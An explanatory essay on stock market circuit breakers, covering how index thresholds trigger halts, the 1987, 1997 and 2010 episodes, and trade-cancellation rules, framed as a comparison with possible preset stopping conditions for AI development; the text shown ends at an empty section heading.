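# Stock market circuit breakers as automatic triggers, and whether AI could have an equivalent

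## How a fall in a share index halts trading

A market-wide circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading in all shares when a share index falls by a preset percentage from its previous close (its value at the end of the last trading day). The name comes from the switch that cuts an electrical circuit when the current gets dangerously high. United States exchanges introduced their first one in 1988, a year after the crash of October 1987, and other countries, including China and South Korea, later adopted their own. During a halt, the exchanges stop matching buyers with sellers for several minutes or for the rest of the day. This gives people who were selling in a hurry time to find out what has happened and lets potential buyers enter the market before trading resumes.

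A circuit breaker halts trading when a share index falls to a threshold that the exchanges know before the day starts. A computer compares the index with the threshold, whereas many emergency measures in finance depend on an official judging that things have gone far enough. An equivalent for artificial intelligence would be a condition, fixed in advance, at which developers would have to stop or slow down. Anyone who wants such a condition would want it, above all, to trigger automatically. Whether it could depends on the details of how a fall in prices leads to a halt.

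### From share prices to an index

An index condenses the prices of many shares into one figure. The United States rule uses the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large companies and gives each a weight according to its market value. A private company, S&P Dow Jones Indices, calculates it. In outline the formula is

Index = (P₁ × Q₁ + P₂ × Q₂ + … + Pₙ × Qₙ) / D

Here P is the price of one share of a company, Q is the number of that company's shares that the index counts, and D is the divisor. The sum on top runs to trillions of dollars, and dividing by D reduces it to a figure in the thousands. S&P also adjusts the divisor when a company joins or leaves, so that the change in membership does not itself move the index. During an ordinary trading day, Q and D stay fixed and only the prices change.

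That makes the percentage change easy to work out. If a company's price changes by a fraction r, its market value changes by P × Q × r. Add up these changes for all the members, divide by the total value at the previous close, and D cancels:

Change in index = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + … + wₙ × rₙ

Each w is a company's weight, its part of the total value at the previous close.

An index might cover three companies with 10 million shares each, priced at $50, $30 and $20. Their total value is $1,000 million, and dividing it by a divisor of one million gives an index of 1,000. The next day the prices fall by 10%, 5% and 2.5%, to $45, $28.50 and $19.50. The total is now $930 million and the index is 930, down 7%. This is also the average of the three falls weighted by each company's share of the starting value, which is half of 10% plus three tenths of 5% plus a fifth of 2.5%.

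Some shares may rise even when the index falls by 7%. But a company with 7% of the index's total value would have to become worthless in a day to cause such a fall alone, so in practice a fall that large means heavy selling across much of the market.

### The rule in force

Three thresholds apply, each measured by the S&P 500's fall from the previous close. *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), from the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), and *U.S. Market Wide Circuit Breaker FAQ* (2025), from Cboe, another large exchange operator, give the same figures. The table also shows what each threshold would mean after a close of 7,000. All times are Eastern.

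| Level | Fall from previous close | Index value after a close of 7,000 | Response before 3:25 p.m. | Response from 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 6,510 | Halt of at least 15 minutes | None |
| 2 | 13% | 6,090 | Halt of at least 15 minutes | None |
| 3 | 20% | 5,600 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day. Suppose the index closes at 7,000 on Monday and falls to 6,510 at 10:00 on Tuesday. Trading stops until 10:15 at the earliest. The index then climbs to 6,700 and drops through 6,510 again at noon, but trading continues because the Level 1 halt has already happened that day. At 1:30 p.m. the index reaches 6,090 and trading stops a second time. Level 2's 13% fall is measured from Monday's close, so the index reaches it after falling another 420 points from 6,510, or about 6.5%. If the index reaches 5,600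 at 3:40 p.m., the market closes until Wednesday. If the index had first reached 6,510 at 3:25 p.m., trading would have continued.

The rule does not cover slower declines. If the index fell 6% a day for three days, it would drop from 7,000 to about 5,814 without triggering a halt. No rise in the S&P 500, however steep, halts the whole share market.

Traders can calculate each day's thresholds as soon as the previous day's trading ends. On a Thursday when the S&P 500 fell by as much as 3.8%, Lanz reported in *S&P 500 Plunges, Wall Street Fears Circuit Breaker* that the first halt would come at 7,150.41 points. Since the first halt comes at a 7% fall, this implies a previous close of roughly 7,688.6.

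A circuit breaker may also work only during certain hours. An earlier version of the New York rule, reproduced by the blog BrokeAndBroker, defines a market decline as one between 9:30 a.m. and 4:00 p.m. Those hours covered most trading when exchanges opened only in the daytime, but some exchanges plan to stay open longer. Cboe plans to trade shares almost around the clock on weekdays from December 2026, subject to approval, according to The TRADE's *Cboe files SEC proposal to shift to near 24/5 equities trading*. A rule limited to the earlier hours would not respond to a collapse at 2:00 a.m. until 9:30 a.m.

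The present thresholds date from 2012 and replaced two earlier sets, of which the first proved too narrow and the second too wide. They ran as a pilot for ten years before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates United States share markets, made them permanent in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). Minor details are still changing. On 4 November 2026, the SEC (2026) gave notice that the exchange IEX was amending its rule on how trading resumes after a Level 3 halt.

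### From the reading to the halt

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the fullest description of how the circuit breakers work. The group's members represented the exchanges and the brokerage industry's own regulator, and its advisers came from large trading and investment firms.

Before the market opens, at 7:00 a.m. and again at 8:00 a.m., a securities information processor calculates the three thresholds from the index's value at 4:00 p.m. the day before and sends them to its subscribers. A securities information processor is a shared utility that combines prices and trades from all the exchanges into one public feed. There are two, which cover shares listed on different exchanges, and one of them monitors the index for the entire market.

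From 9:30 a.m., S&P Dow Jones Indices calculates the index every second, and Cboe relays each value to the processor. At first the index mixes new prices with old ones, because it updates as each company's shares begin to trade. The processor's software tracks the percentage fall and, once it reaches 7%, generates a "Breach Level 1" message, which both processors send out.

That message alone does not stop any share from trading. Each share's primary listing exchange, the one where the company chose to list, responds to the breach by sending a halt message for every share on its list. Together, these lists cover more than 9,000 securities. The markets for options, which are contracts giving a right to buy or sell at a set price, also halt because their own rules require them to follow the share market.

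After 15 minutes, the listing exchanges hold auctions to collect waiting orders and find a price at which to restart trading, and they send a "Resume" message for each share. Other exchanges do not trade a share until its listing exchange has reopened it. On NYSE's listing exchanges, a share that has not reopened by 3:50 p.m. stays halted until the closing auction.

Exchanges had little to decide when trading halted on 18 March 2020, judging by the notices they sent to traders, which the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021) reproduces. The S&P 500 crossed the threshold at 12:56:17 p.m., and Cboe's notice listed the same second as the start of the halt. In its notice, the New York Stock Exchange gave the cause as "a 7 percent decline in the S&P 500 index", cited the rule by number and announced a reopening at 1:11:17 p.m.

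### Limits on futures and on single shares

Two other mechanisms operate close to the circuit breaker, and news reports sometimes confuse them with it.

Index futures are contracts whose value follows an index, and they trade for most of the night, when the main share market is closed. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) sets price limits on them, which forbid trades beyond a certain price but leave the market open for trades within it. According to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, S&P 500 futures can move at most 7% up or down overnight from a reference price, which CME takes from the last 30 seconds before the share market closes at 4:00 p.m. During the share market's hours, only downward limits apply, at 7%, 13% and 20%.

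S&P 500 futures cannot trigger the circuit breaker. If they fall to their 7% limit while the index is down 6.8%, they keep trading within the limit and shares trade as before. The futures halt if, and only if, the share market halts under its own rule. They restart after 10 minutes, five minutes before shares can, so that there is a current futures price when shares reopen.

On 23 November 2026 futures on the Nasdaq-100, an index heavy in technology companies, jumped 7% about ten minutes before the share market opened, on news that Nvidia had reinstated its chief executive. CoinGape's *Nasdaq Halts Futures Trading After 7% Surge, Stocks Surge at Market Open* (2026) called this a circuit-breaker halt, but explained that contracts could not trade above a certain level, which is a price limit. There may also have been a short halt, because CME Group's separate *Frequently Asked Questions* on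 futures other than those on the S&P 500 describes a two-minute pause whenever a contract moves more than 3.5% within an hour overnight. Neither the limit nor the pause is part of the circuit-breaker rule for shares, and shares opened as usual that morning.

The Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) rule pauses trading in a single share when its price leaves a band that moves with recent prices. In an example from NYSE (2015), the band for a large company's share above $3 was 5% either way for most of the day. A share can pause this way on a calm day while the rest of the market keeps trading. In preparation for overnight share trading, the exchanges behind the LULD Plan have proposed temporary bands of 20% for those hours.

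### Where people still act

People still have a role in the process. On each of the four days in March 2020 when the index fell 7%, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call before the index reached that threshold. Staff of the other exchanges, the regulators and the clearing houses joined the call, which stayed open until every share was trading again. The participants used it to coordinate and had no vote on whether to halt trading.

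The MWCB Working Group explains, however, that one market, CME, depended on the call because it did not receive the processors' feeds. Its staff waited to hear of the breach and then halted the futures by hand, which took about a minute each time. About 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime, and CME let all of them stand, whereas the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had come through late.

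This has partly changed. In its 2022 order, the SEC noted that the Nasdaq options markets had sped up their response to halt messages, and CME has since changed its price limits and restart time. In its current answers on S&P 500 futures, CME states when trading must halt but not whether a person still has to stop it. The manual step may well remain, but it affects how quickly one market halts, not whether the index reached the threshold.

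People have more discretion once the halt is in force. In some reopening auctions in New York, a market maker, a firm with a duty to keep trading orderly in particular shares, has to choose the price by hand. This is one reason the rule sets a minimum halt of 15 minutes but no maximum. After a Level 3 closure, someone must also decide what expiring contracts are worth. For index options that pay out in cash, Cboe expects a panel under the Options Clearing Corporation, which guarantees options trades, to set the value, probably from the next trading day's opening prices.

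### Three kinds of dispute

People can object to a halt in quite different ways, and the differences matter for any comparison with AI. The earlier example of a close of 7,000 and a halt at 10:00 the next morning can illustrate these differences.

A trading firm with orders open at that moment might dispute the reading. It might complain that the index calculator had received the wrong share price for one company, and that the index was really at 6,512 and so had never fallen to 6,510.

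A pension fund might accept that the index stood at 6,510 but dispute the rule, objecting that a 7% fall is far too small to justify closing a whole market, or that the halt stopped it from selling shares when it needed to.

A dispute over a decision could arise if the index goes on to fall 20% and the market closes. Suppose the panel then values the expiring options from the next morning's opening prices, after a rebound. An investor whose options would have paid more at the previous afternoon's prices may complain that the panel used its discretion badly, but she has no complaint about the threshold or the index.

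A dispute over the rule can sound like a dispute over the reading. The rule refers to the published S&P 500, so someone who argues that 500 large companies give a poor picture of thousands of smaller ones is disputing the choice of measure, which is part of the rule, even if the complaint sounds like "the market had not really fallen 7%". There is very little room to dispute the reading itself, because that requires showing that the published value was wrong by the index's own method or that it was incorrectly compared with the previous close.

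People may rarely dispute whether the index has fallen far enough to trigger a circuit breaker, but they dispute the rule itself often enough that the SEC requires the exchanges to review it. The exchanges must do so whenever the market falls by 5%, and must send the SEC an analysis with recommendations within six months of any halt.

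## The first rule and the halts of 27 October 1997

Until 1988, no rule halted the whole United States share market when prices fell. The exchanges adopted one because of the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 508 points, or 22.6%. The Dow is an index of 30 large companies and was then the most widely followed measure of American share prices. Its worst one-day fall in the crash of 1929 was 12.8%.

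### What went wrong in October 1987

President Reagan gave a five-member task force 60 days to explain the crash. Its chairman was Nicholas Brady, an investment banker who later became Treasury Secretary, and its findings became known as the Brady Report.

According to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), the fall began with bad news about the trade deficit and a proposed tax law. It grew because of portfolio insurance, a strategy in which an investor tries to limit losses by selling more as prices fall. Those sales lowered prices further, which led to more sales, and other firms sold early because they expected this. On 19 October 1987, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold futures contracts equivalent to another $2.8 billion.

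The next day the markets came close to shutting down, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), a committee of the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the two market regulators. By midday sell orders so outnumbered buy orders that trading in many individual shares had stopped, and several options and futures exchanges had suspended trading without coordinating with one another. There were rumours that some clearing houses, which guarantee that both sides of a trade get what they are owed, were in financial trouble. The Federal Reserve provided funds and reassurance. Share prices rallied that afternoon and the Dow closed up 6%.

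### The Brady Report's argument

The task force's case for circuit breakers has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Markets can absorb only a limited volume of one-sided selling.
2. When selling exceeds that limit, trading breaks down whether or not a rule provides for a halt.
3. Shares, futures and options are in effect one market, so a breakdown in one of them spreads trouble to the others.
4. Exchanges should therefore plan halts in advance and apply them to all these markets together.

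The evidence for the second premise came from the crash, when the New York Stock Exchange's electronic order system clogged, communication lines jammed, and some market makers were slow to respond. The task force called these failures "ad hoc circuit breakers".

The clogged order system also supported the third premise. Traders used it for index arbitrage, which means buying in the cheaper of the share and futures markets and selling in the other. When the system clogged, they had to stop, and the futures market lost badly needed buyers. Futures sank below the level of share prices, and the gap put more downward pressure on shares. The clogging also made large computer-driven sales difficult, which might have seemed helpful to anyone looking only at the share market.

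The task force also expected planned halts to have benefits. Firms could use the time to settle what they owed and check that everyone was solvent. Exchanges could publish the imbalance between buy and sell orders, which might attract bargain hunters. Portfolio insurers would be less likely to believe they could sell huge amounts quickly, because everyone would know beforehand that trading might stop.

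It conceded that a halt can disrupt hedging and trap investors who want to sell. But it argued that a violent enough market traps them anyway, so it is "far better to design and implement coherent, coordinated circuit breaker mechanisms in advance".

This answer is convincing only where trading is about to break down. Otherwise the halt traps investors in a market they could have left, for no benefit. The choice of threshold therefore matters a great deal, and the task force's recommendation left it open. Its examples of circuit breakers included limits on volume and halts when orders fall out of balance. Either would have measured the strain on trading more directly than an index does. The exchanges chose an index, which is easy to read but only a rough guide to whether trading is about to fail.

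### Objections in 1988

Some details of the task force's proposals leaked, and Wall Street traders criticised the proposals as too radical before publication, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (1988).

In May 1988 the President's Working Group proposed a one-hour halt if the Dow fell 250 points from its previous close and a two-hour halt if it fell 400 points. Robert Kirby, who had sat on Brady's task force, thought this far too timid. "At 250 points, they must be out the window ledge by then," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*. He wanted to make halts a routine part of trading by experimenting with rules such as a 15-minute halt after a 100-point fall, which was a little under 5% at the time.

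Gould (1988) argued in testimony that prices must be free to move to new levels, and that narrow limits that often shut the market would be a "self-defeating" cure. He did not regard daily volatility as a threat to the financial system.

Kirby and Gould disagreed about what a halt is for. Kirby wanted a regular pause to calm people before they panicked, while Gould thought a halt made sense only when the system itself was in danger. Neither had evidence from a market-wide halt, because no such rule had ever triggered one.

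### A threshold that shrank

In October 1988 the exchanges adopted the 250-point and 400-point thresholds, which then equalled falls of about 12% and 19%. They triggered the one-hour and two-hour halts that the President's Working Group had proposed. The halts covered shares, options and index futures.

A threshold in points becomes a smaller percentage as the index rises:

Threshold in percent = threshold in points / previous close × 100

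A fall of 250 points is 11.9% when the Dow is at 2,100, 6% at 4,200, and 4% at 6,300. At 6,300, the unchanged rule would halt trading after a percentage fall a third as large as its designers intended.

The table outlines what happened over the next nine years. The closes for 1988 and 1996 are approximate, calculated from the percentages that regulators gave.

| Date | Dow's previous close | Threshold for the first halt | Threshold for the second halt |
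|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | about 2,100 | 250 points, or 12% | 400 points, or 19% |
| 13 October 1989 | 2,759.84 | 250 points, or 9.1% | 400 points, or 14.5% |
| July 1996 | about 5,600 | 250 points, or 4.5% | 400 points, or 7% |
| 27 October 1997 | 7,715.41 | 350 points, or 4.5% | 550 points, or 7.1% |

On 13 October 1989 the Dow fell 6.91%, but trading continued because the fall was only 190.58 points. By 1997 a smaller percentage fall could trigger a halt.

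The President's Working Group had foreseen the problem in 1988 and expected quarterly reviews to keep the thresholds near 12% and 20%, but the exchanges left them unchanged for more than eight years. On 8 March 1996 a sell-off came close to halting the market, and a growing number of traders, large investors and academics called the limits outdated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Rethinks Stock Market ‘Circuit Breakers’* (1996).

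In July 1996 regulators approved halving the halts to 30 minutes and one hour, and abolishing the shortened reopening procedures that had let trading resume before the end of the day. The SEC also urged the exchanges to raise the thresholds, and did so again in October. The Dow was still climbing, and soon a fall of 4.1% would have been enough to trigger the first halt, as the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers* reported.

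On 31 January 1997 the SEC approved thresholds of 350 and 550 points. It considered them a substantial improvement but still too low, and approved them for only a year. By late October, as the table shows, the Dow had risen so much that the new thresholds were about the same percentages of the index as the old ones had been in July 1996.

The threshold for another 1988 rule, the New York Stock Exchange's "collar", shrank even further as a percentage of the Dow. The collar restricted index arbitrage whenever the Dow moved 50 points up or down, which its designers had intended to be about 2.5%. By early 1998, 50 points was less than 0.7%, and the collar was taking effect more than once a day on average. The threshold for the exchange's sidecar, a five-minute delay for computer-driven program orders, had shrunk in the same way.

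### The afternoon of 27 October 1997

A currency crisis that had started in Thailand reached Hong Kong in October 1997, and investors began to worry about the profits of American companies. On Monday 27 October Hong Kong's main share index fell 5.8%, and New York opened lower. The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), by the staff of its market regulation division, gives an almost minute-by-minute account of what followed.

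The Dow had closed on Friday at 7,715.41, so the 350-point threshold lay at 7,365.41 and the 550-point threshold at 7,165.41. At its lowest point before noon on Monday, the Dow was down 2.37%, and it had fallen further during six earlier trading days that year.

At 1:59 p.m. the Dow was down 343.56 points, less than seven short of a halt. It then recovered about 70 points in eleven minutes before falling again. At 2:36 p.m. it was down 354.36 points, or 4.59%, past the threshold of 350 points, or 4.54%. Trading in shares, options and index futures stopped for 30 minutes, the first halt since the exchanges adopted the rule.

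Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., and for a few minutes the Dow barely moved. At around 3:10 the price of S&P 500 futures began to drop quickly, and share prices followed. The Dow reached the 550-point threshold at 3:30 p.m. The rule required a one-hour halt, but only half an hour remained before the normal close, so the market shut for the day. The Dow closed at 7,161.15, down 554.26 points, or 7.18%.

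On Tuesday the Dow lost another 2.6% by 10:06 a.m., then rallied and closed up 4.71%.

### Whether the halts were needed

The SEC staff examined trading records for the 30 companies in the Dow and the ten largest on Nasdaq, and interviewed traders at the twelve most active brokerage firms and three large mutual fund groups. They concluded that the first halt had come far too early. The Dow had fallen by at least 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945. All the firms interviewed said the 350-point threshold was too low, and none reported panic selling by its own customers or traders.

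Traders have an interest in an open market, so their opinion alone would not prove much, but the way trading resumed supports them. After the halt, half of the S&P 500 shares on the New York Stock Exchange reopened within two minutes, compared with six minutes at the morning opening on 23 October, the staff's comparison day. A large backlog of sell orders would have slowed the reopening. The exchange published price indications for only a few shares during the halt because there were so few serious imbalances to report. The President's Working Group called the halt an "unnecessary interruption to trading".

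By this time, share prices had risen so much that the rule halted trading after a fall of less than 5%, which was close to the early halt Kirby had wanted in 1988. Most firms found the halt harmless but of little use, and their traders waited for it to end. This is some evidence against Kirby's idea, but a single 30-minute halt, the first anyone had experienced, is a poor test of a short pause that traders are used to.

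The halts of 27 October are an even poorer test of the Brady Report's argument, which concerns a market about to break down. Liquidity, the ability to buy or sell quickly without moving the price much, had weakened that day but was nowhere near exhausted. The SEC staff acknowledged that the day could not show how the rule would work in a severe decline.

### Selling before the door closed

Traders who expect a halt may also hurry to sell before it starts, which pushes the index towards the threshold. This is called the magnet effect, and the staff looked for it before each of the two halts.

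They judged the evidence on the 350-point threshold to be mixed. The rebound at 1:59 p.m., only seven points short of a halt, is hard to explain if the threshold was pulling prices down. Another of their reasons for doubting this, that volume did not increase appreciably just before the halt, is weak. They compared the 17.7 million shares traded between 2:30 and 2:36 with the 18.4 million traded in the previous ten minutes. Per minute, volume rose from about 1.8 million shares to almost 3 million as the Dow approached the threshold. This could have been a rush to sell before the halt, but falling prices often bring heavier trading anyway.

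The case is stronger for the 550-point threshold. Between 9:30 a.m. and 1:03 p.m., S&P 500 shares fell by about 0.01% a minute. The rate of decline rose to 0.03% in the period before the first halt and to 0.10% between 3:06 and 3:30 p.m. Trading costs also rose. The staff measured them by the effective spread, which is twice the distance between a trade's price and the midpoint of the best buying and selling quotes. For S&P 500 shares on the New York Stock Exchange, the spread rose from 10.6 cents a share in the morning to 18.1 cents in those last 24 minutes.

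The interviews suggest how the threshold could have had this effect. During the halt, most traders assumed that the Dow's loss would reach 550 points and that the market would then stay shut until Tuesday. Anyone who needed to reduce risk that day had to do so at once, and index futures were the quickest way. At least one active firm moved all of its remaining hedging from shares to futures after 3:07 p.m. Share traders took the drop in futures prices as a sign that the second halt was near, and some who had been buying earlier in the day held back.

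On this account, the pressure came largely from the early close, and a one-hour halt at midday might have created little of it. The firms could not separate the two influences. The sharpest one-minute falls came in two bursts, and the decline slowed just before the 3:30 halt, whereas a simple magnet effect would predict a steady acceleration. The staff concluded that the 550-point threshold may have added to the selling, but that one afternoon could not prove it.

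The early close also cost one firm an estimated $1 million or more by preventing it from closing out an options position. Traders warned that many firms could have suffered severe losses if a large number of options had expired that day.

### Nobody denied the 350 points

Almost everyone the SEC staff interviewed thought that trading should have continued, and at least one firm had lost money because it stopped. These people had good reason to dispute the measured fall in the Dow if they could. In the staff's account, however, they objected only to the rule, saying that the 350-point threshold was too low and that a fall of 7% should not have closed the market early. The staff mention no claim that the Dow had fallen less than 350 points.

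The published values also agree closely. On the evening of the halts, CNNfn's *Dow's drop sparks curbs* (1997) reported that the Dow was down 354.37 points when trading stopped. The SEC staff's figure, published eleven months later, was 354.36.

Early reports put the start of the first halt at 2:35 p.m., but the New York Stock Exchange later told the SEC that its systems had recorded 2:35:50, and it used 3:06 as the official reopening time. The difference changed when the halt should end by at most a minute and did not affect whether the Dow had reached the threshold.

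Late prices might have given someone grounds for a dispute, because an index calculated from old prices can differ from one calculated from current prices. Some firms reported delays that afternoon, but most of them were traders in Nasdaq shares, and the Dow included no Nasdaq companies in 1997.

### The rule of April 1998

Regulators and exchanges met within a month to discuss changes. They generally agreed that the thresholds should rise and that the market should be able to close at its normal time. In testimony the following year, the SEC said that "markets operate best when they are open" and that exceptions should be very rare.

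The new rule took effect on 15 April 1998, with thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%. The length of a halt depended on when the Dow reached the threshold:

| Fall in the Dow | Before 1:00 p.m. | 1:00 to 1:59 p.m. | 2:00 to 2:29 p.m. | From 2:30 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | No halt |
| 20% | 2 hours | 1 hour | Rest of the day | Rest of the day |
| 30% | Rest of the day | Rest of the day | Rest of the day | Rest of the day |

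Under this rule, the Dow's 554-point fall on 27 October would have been too small to cause a halt. Even a 10% fall could no longer end trading early. The exchanges kept a full closure for a 30% fall, and the SEC staff defended it with the Brady Report's reasoning that the market might in practice stop for the day anyway in so large a decline.

The exchanges also stopped the thresholds from shrinking for years as a percentage of the Dow. At the start of each quarter, the New York Stock Exchange converted the three percentages into points, using the Dow's average close in the previous month. An average of 8,000 would give a first threshold of 800 points. If the Dow then climbed to 8,800 before the quarter ended, 800 points would be a fall of only 9.1%, but the threshold would be reset the next quarter.

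The 1997 halts have made the exchanges wary of low thresholds. In 2021, the MWCB Working Group considered lowering the first threshold from 7% to 5% but decided against it because earlier triggers had been too low.

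## The crash of 6 May 2010, when no halt was triggered

The thresholds of April 1998 stayed in force for more than a decade without causing a halt. On 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash, the Dow fell 9.2% and recovered most of the loss within minutes, while trading continued throughout. The exchanges had widened their thresholds because the halts of 1997 came too early, but after the flash crash many people thought there should have been a halt.

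### Twenty minutes in the afternoon

In the United States, the SEC regulates shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures. Their staffs investigated the crash together, and their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), is the standard account.

Prices were already falling that day because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. one large investor began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, the most heavily traded S&P 500 futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The regulators did not name the investor, but according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), press reports had widely identified it as the asset manager Waddell & Reed.

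The investor used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth with each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although there were few new buyers. Between 2:41 and 2:45 p.m. the E-mini fell more than 5%, and share prices followed it down.

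A second problem developed in individual shares. Many firms had set their automated systems to stop trading when prices moved too sharply, so that staff could check the data. As these firms withdrew, some sell orders could be matched only with stub quotes, which are placeholder prices that market makers enter but don't expect anyone to trade at. Some shares sold for a penny, and others for as much as $100,000.

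The Dow reached its lowest point at about 2:47 p.m., down nearly 1,000 points, and roughly $1 trillion of market value had disappeared. By 3:00 p.m. most shares were trading near their earlier prices again. The Dow closed 3.2% lower.

### Why trading continued

The exchanges' rule could not have halted trading that afternoon, for two separate reasons.

One reason no halt was triggered is that the Dow did not fall far enough. The 10% threshold for the second quarter of 2010 was 1,050 points, and the Dow's loss peaked at about 998.

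The other was the time of day. Under the 1998 schedule, a 10% fall could not halt trading from 2:30 p.m., so a further drop of 52 points at 2:47 p.m. would not have triggered a halt. Only a 20% fall could have stopped trading at that hour, and it would have closed the market until the next day.

The trigger therefore worked as written. Connault (2020), a researcher at the exchange IEX, notes that the circuit breaker was right not to halt trading under its 10% threshold, but that the consensus afterwards was that a halt would have been better. The dispute was about the rule, since nobody disputed how far the market had fallen.

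The Dow was also a poor guide to where trading had broken down. The SEC later said the volatility affected many individual securities but was not broad enough to trigger the market-wide halt. According to preliminary staff figures from the SEC (2010), 227 of the 326 affected securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments but trade like a single share. Only twelve were in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and none were in the Dow.

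The Brady Report had recommended planned halts for markets that were about to break down. Trading was halted in 1997 while the market was still working reasonably well, but not in 2010, when many buyers had gone. The index was measured correctly both times, but it was a poor indicator of whether people could still trade at sensible prices.

### Five seconds in the futures market

One automatic mechanism did stop trading that afternoon, but only in the E-mini. CME's software checks for chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. If a chain would push the price beyond a preset range, the software pauses trading so that other orders can arrive.

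It paused trading at 2:45:28 p.m. for five seconds. The regulators found that selling pressure eased during the pause and more buyers came in. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

The five-second pause probably helped by interrupting a chain of automatic orders. It was too short to give people time to think and settle their debts, which is how the Brady Report said a halt could help. The timing suggests that the pause helped stop the fall in prices, but one episode cannot show that prices would have kept falling without it. The pause did not prevent the disorder in individual shares, much of which came afterwards.

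No one at CME had to decide whether the E-mini had fallen too far, and there was little to dispute after the pause. CME Group (2010) testified five days after the crash that no one trading in its markets had reported a trade as an error and that it had cancelled no trades. CME had an interest in defending its own market, but its claim about cancellations is easy to check.

### Choosing 60% after the close

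The share exchanges had a much harder job that evening, with thousands of trades to consider cancelling. Their rules allowed them to cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, meaning trades at prices plainly out of line with the market, but did not specify how far out of line a price had to be on a day like this.

Mary Schapiro, chairman of the SEC, told Congress on 11 May that officials from the exchanges had worked out a common standard for cancelling trades as the markets closed. They took each security's last trade at or before 2:40 p.m. as its reference price, and cancelled any trade between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price 60% or more away from it. They settled on 60% in these discussions rather than taking it from a formula that investors could have looked up that morning.

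If a share traded at $40 at 2:40 p.m., someone who sold it at $15 got it back, because the sale was 62.5% below the reference price. Someone who sold at $17, or 57.5% below, had to accept the loss. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities met the standard for cancellation, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, while many more at badly depressed prices stood.

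Buyers could lose money when the exchanges cancelled their purchases but not their later sales. Suppose a trading firm bought 1,000 of these shares at $15 and sold them a few minutes later at $30. The exchanges cancelled the purchase because it was 62.5% below the reference price. The sale was only 25% below and remained valid, so the firm now owed 1,000 shares it did not have. If the price had returned to $40, replacing them would cost $40,000, and the firm would lose $10,000 even though it had bought when the market badly needed buyers.

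When firms' systems paused while prices were falling, one thing the firms considered before trading again was whether the exchanges might cancel some of their trades and leave them with an unwanted position. In interviews with the CFTC and SEC, many firms objected to the 60% cut-off and to the opaque way the exchanges had set it. The regulators concluded that uncertainty about cancellations can make firms less willing to trade. If firms cannot know the cancellation rule in advance, it may therefore worsen the shortage of buyers whose effects it is meant to repair.

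Braga-Alves and Kulchania (2013), in *The Flash Crash*, found that shares with cancelled trades had lower returns than expected, given the market's general movement, on the day of the crash and the day after. The cancellations did not necessarily cause this, because trading had also broken down most badly in these shares, and that alone could have put investors off.

### Numbers in place of judgement

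Over the next few months the exchanges replaced much of this discretion with figures fixed in advance. In its notice on the new cancellation rules, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc*, the SEC acknowledged reports that the lack of clear guidelines had added to investors' confusion on 6 May. Its sources included a statement by the general counsel of Knight Capital, a large trading firm.

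Some of the new standards depended on another reform. In June 2010 the SEC approved circuit breakers for single shares, which paused trading for five minutes after a price moved 10% within five minutes. Investment Executive reported the standards proposed for trades around such a pause:

| Share price | Exchanges cancel trades at least this far from the price that triggered the pause |
|---|---|
| $25 or less | 10% |
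| More than $25, up to $50 | 5% |
| More than $50 | 3% |

If a $40 share fell to $36 and triggered a pause, the exchanges would cancel any trade that still went through at $34.20 or less. A trader could work out this cutoff as soon as the pause began.

For events that affect many shares at once, the exchanges set a wider standard of 30%. Nasdaq's proposal, in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The NASDAQ Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing*, required the cancellation of every trade within a review period that was priced at least 30% away from the reference price. Sales of the $40 share in the earlier example would be cancelled at $28 or less, compared with $16 or less in 2010.

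Fixing the percentage removed one source of argument, but Nasdaq and the other markets could still choose the review period and the moment from which to take reference prices. That choice matters when prices are falling quickly. A trade at $27 is 32.5% below a reference price of $40, but only 25% below a reference price of $36 taken a minute later.

The SEC (2010) published its decision on the new rules in September 2010. Two years later, trouble at Knight Capital severely tested those rules.

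On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight made more than four million unintended trades in 154 stocks during the first 45 minutes of trading. Knight first estimated its loss at about $440 million, which threatened its survival, and the SEC later put it at more than $460 million. Because so many stocks were involved, the 30% standard applied. Prices had moved that far in only six of them, so the exchanges cancelled only the qualifying trades in those six. Knight reportedly appealed for wider relief, but Schapiro declined to make an exception.

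Knight had made nearly all of these trades by mistake, but the standard for "clearly erroneous" trades measured how far prices had moved. Knight had lost most of its money through enormous numbers of trades at only slightly bad prices, so the people on the other side could rely on keeping those trades. Knight had every reason to dispute the outcome but little hope of showing that prices had moved the required 30%.

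### The revision of 2012

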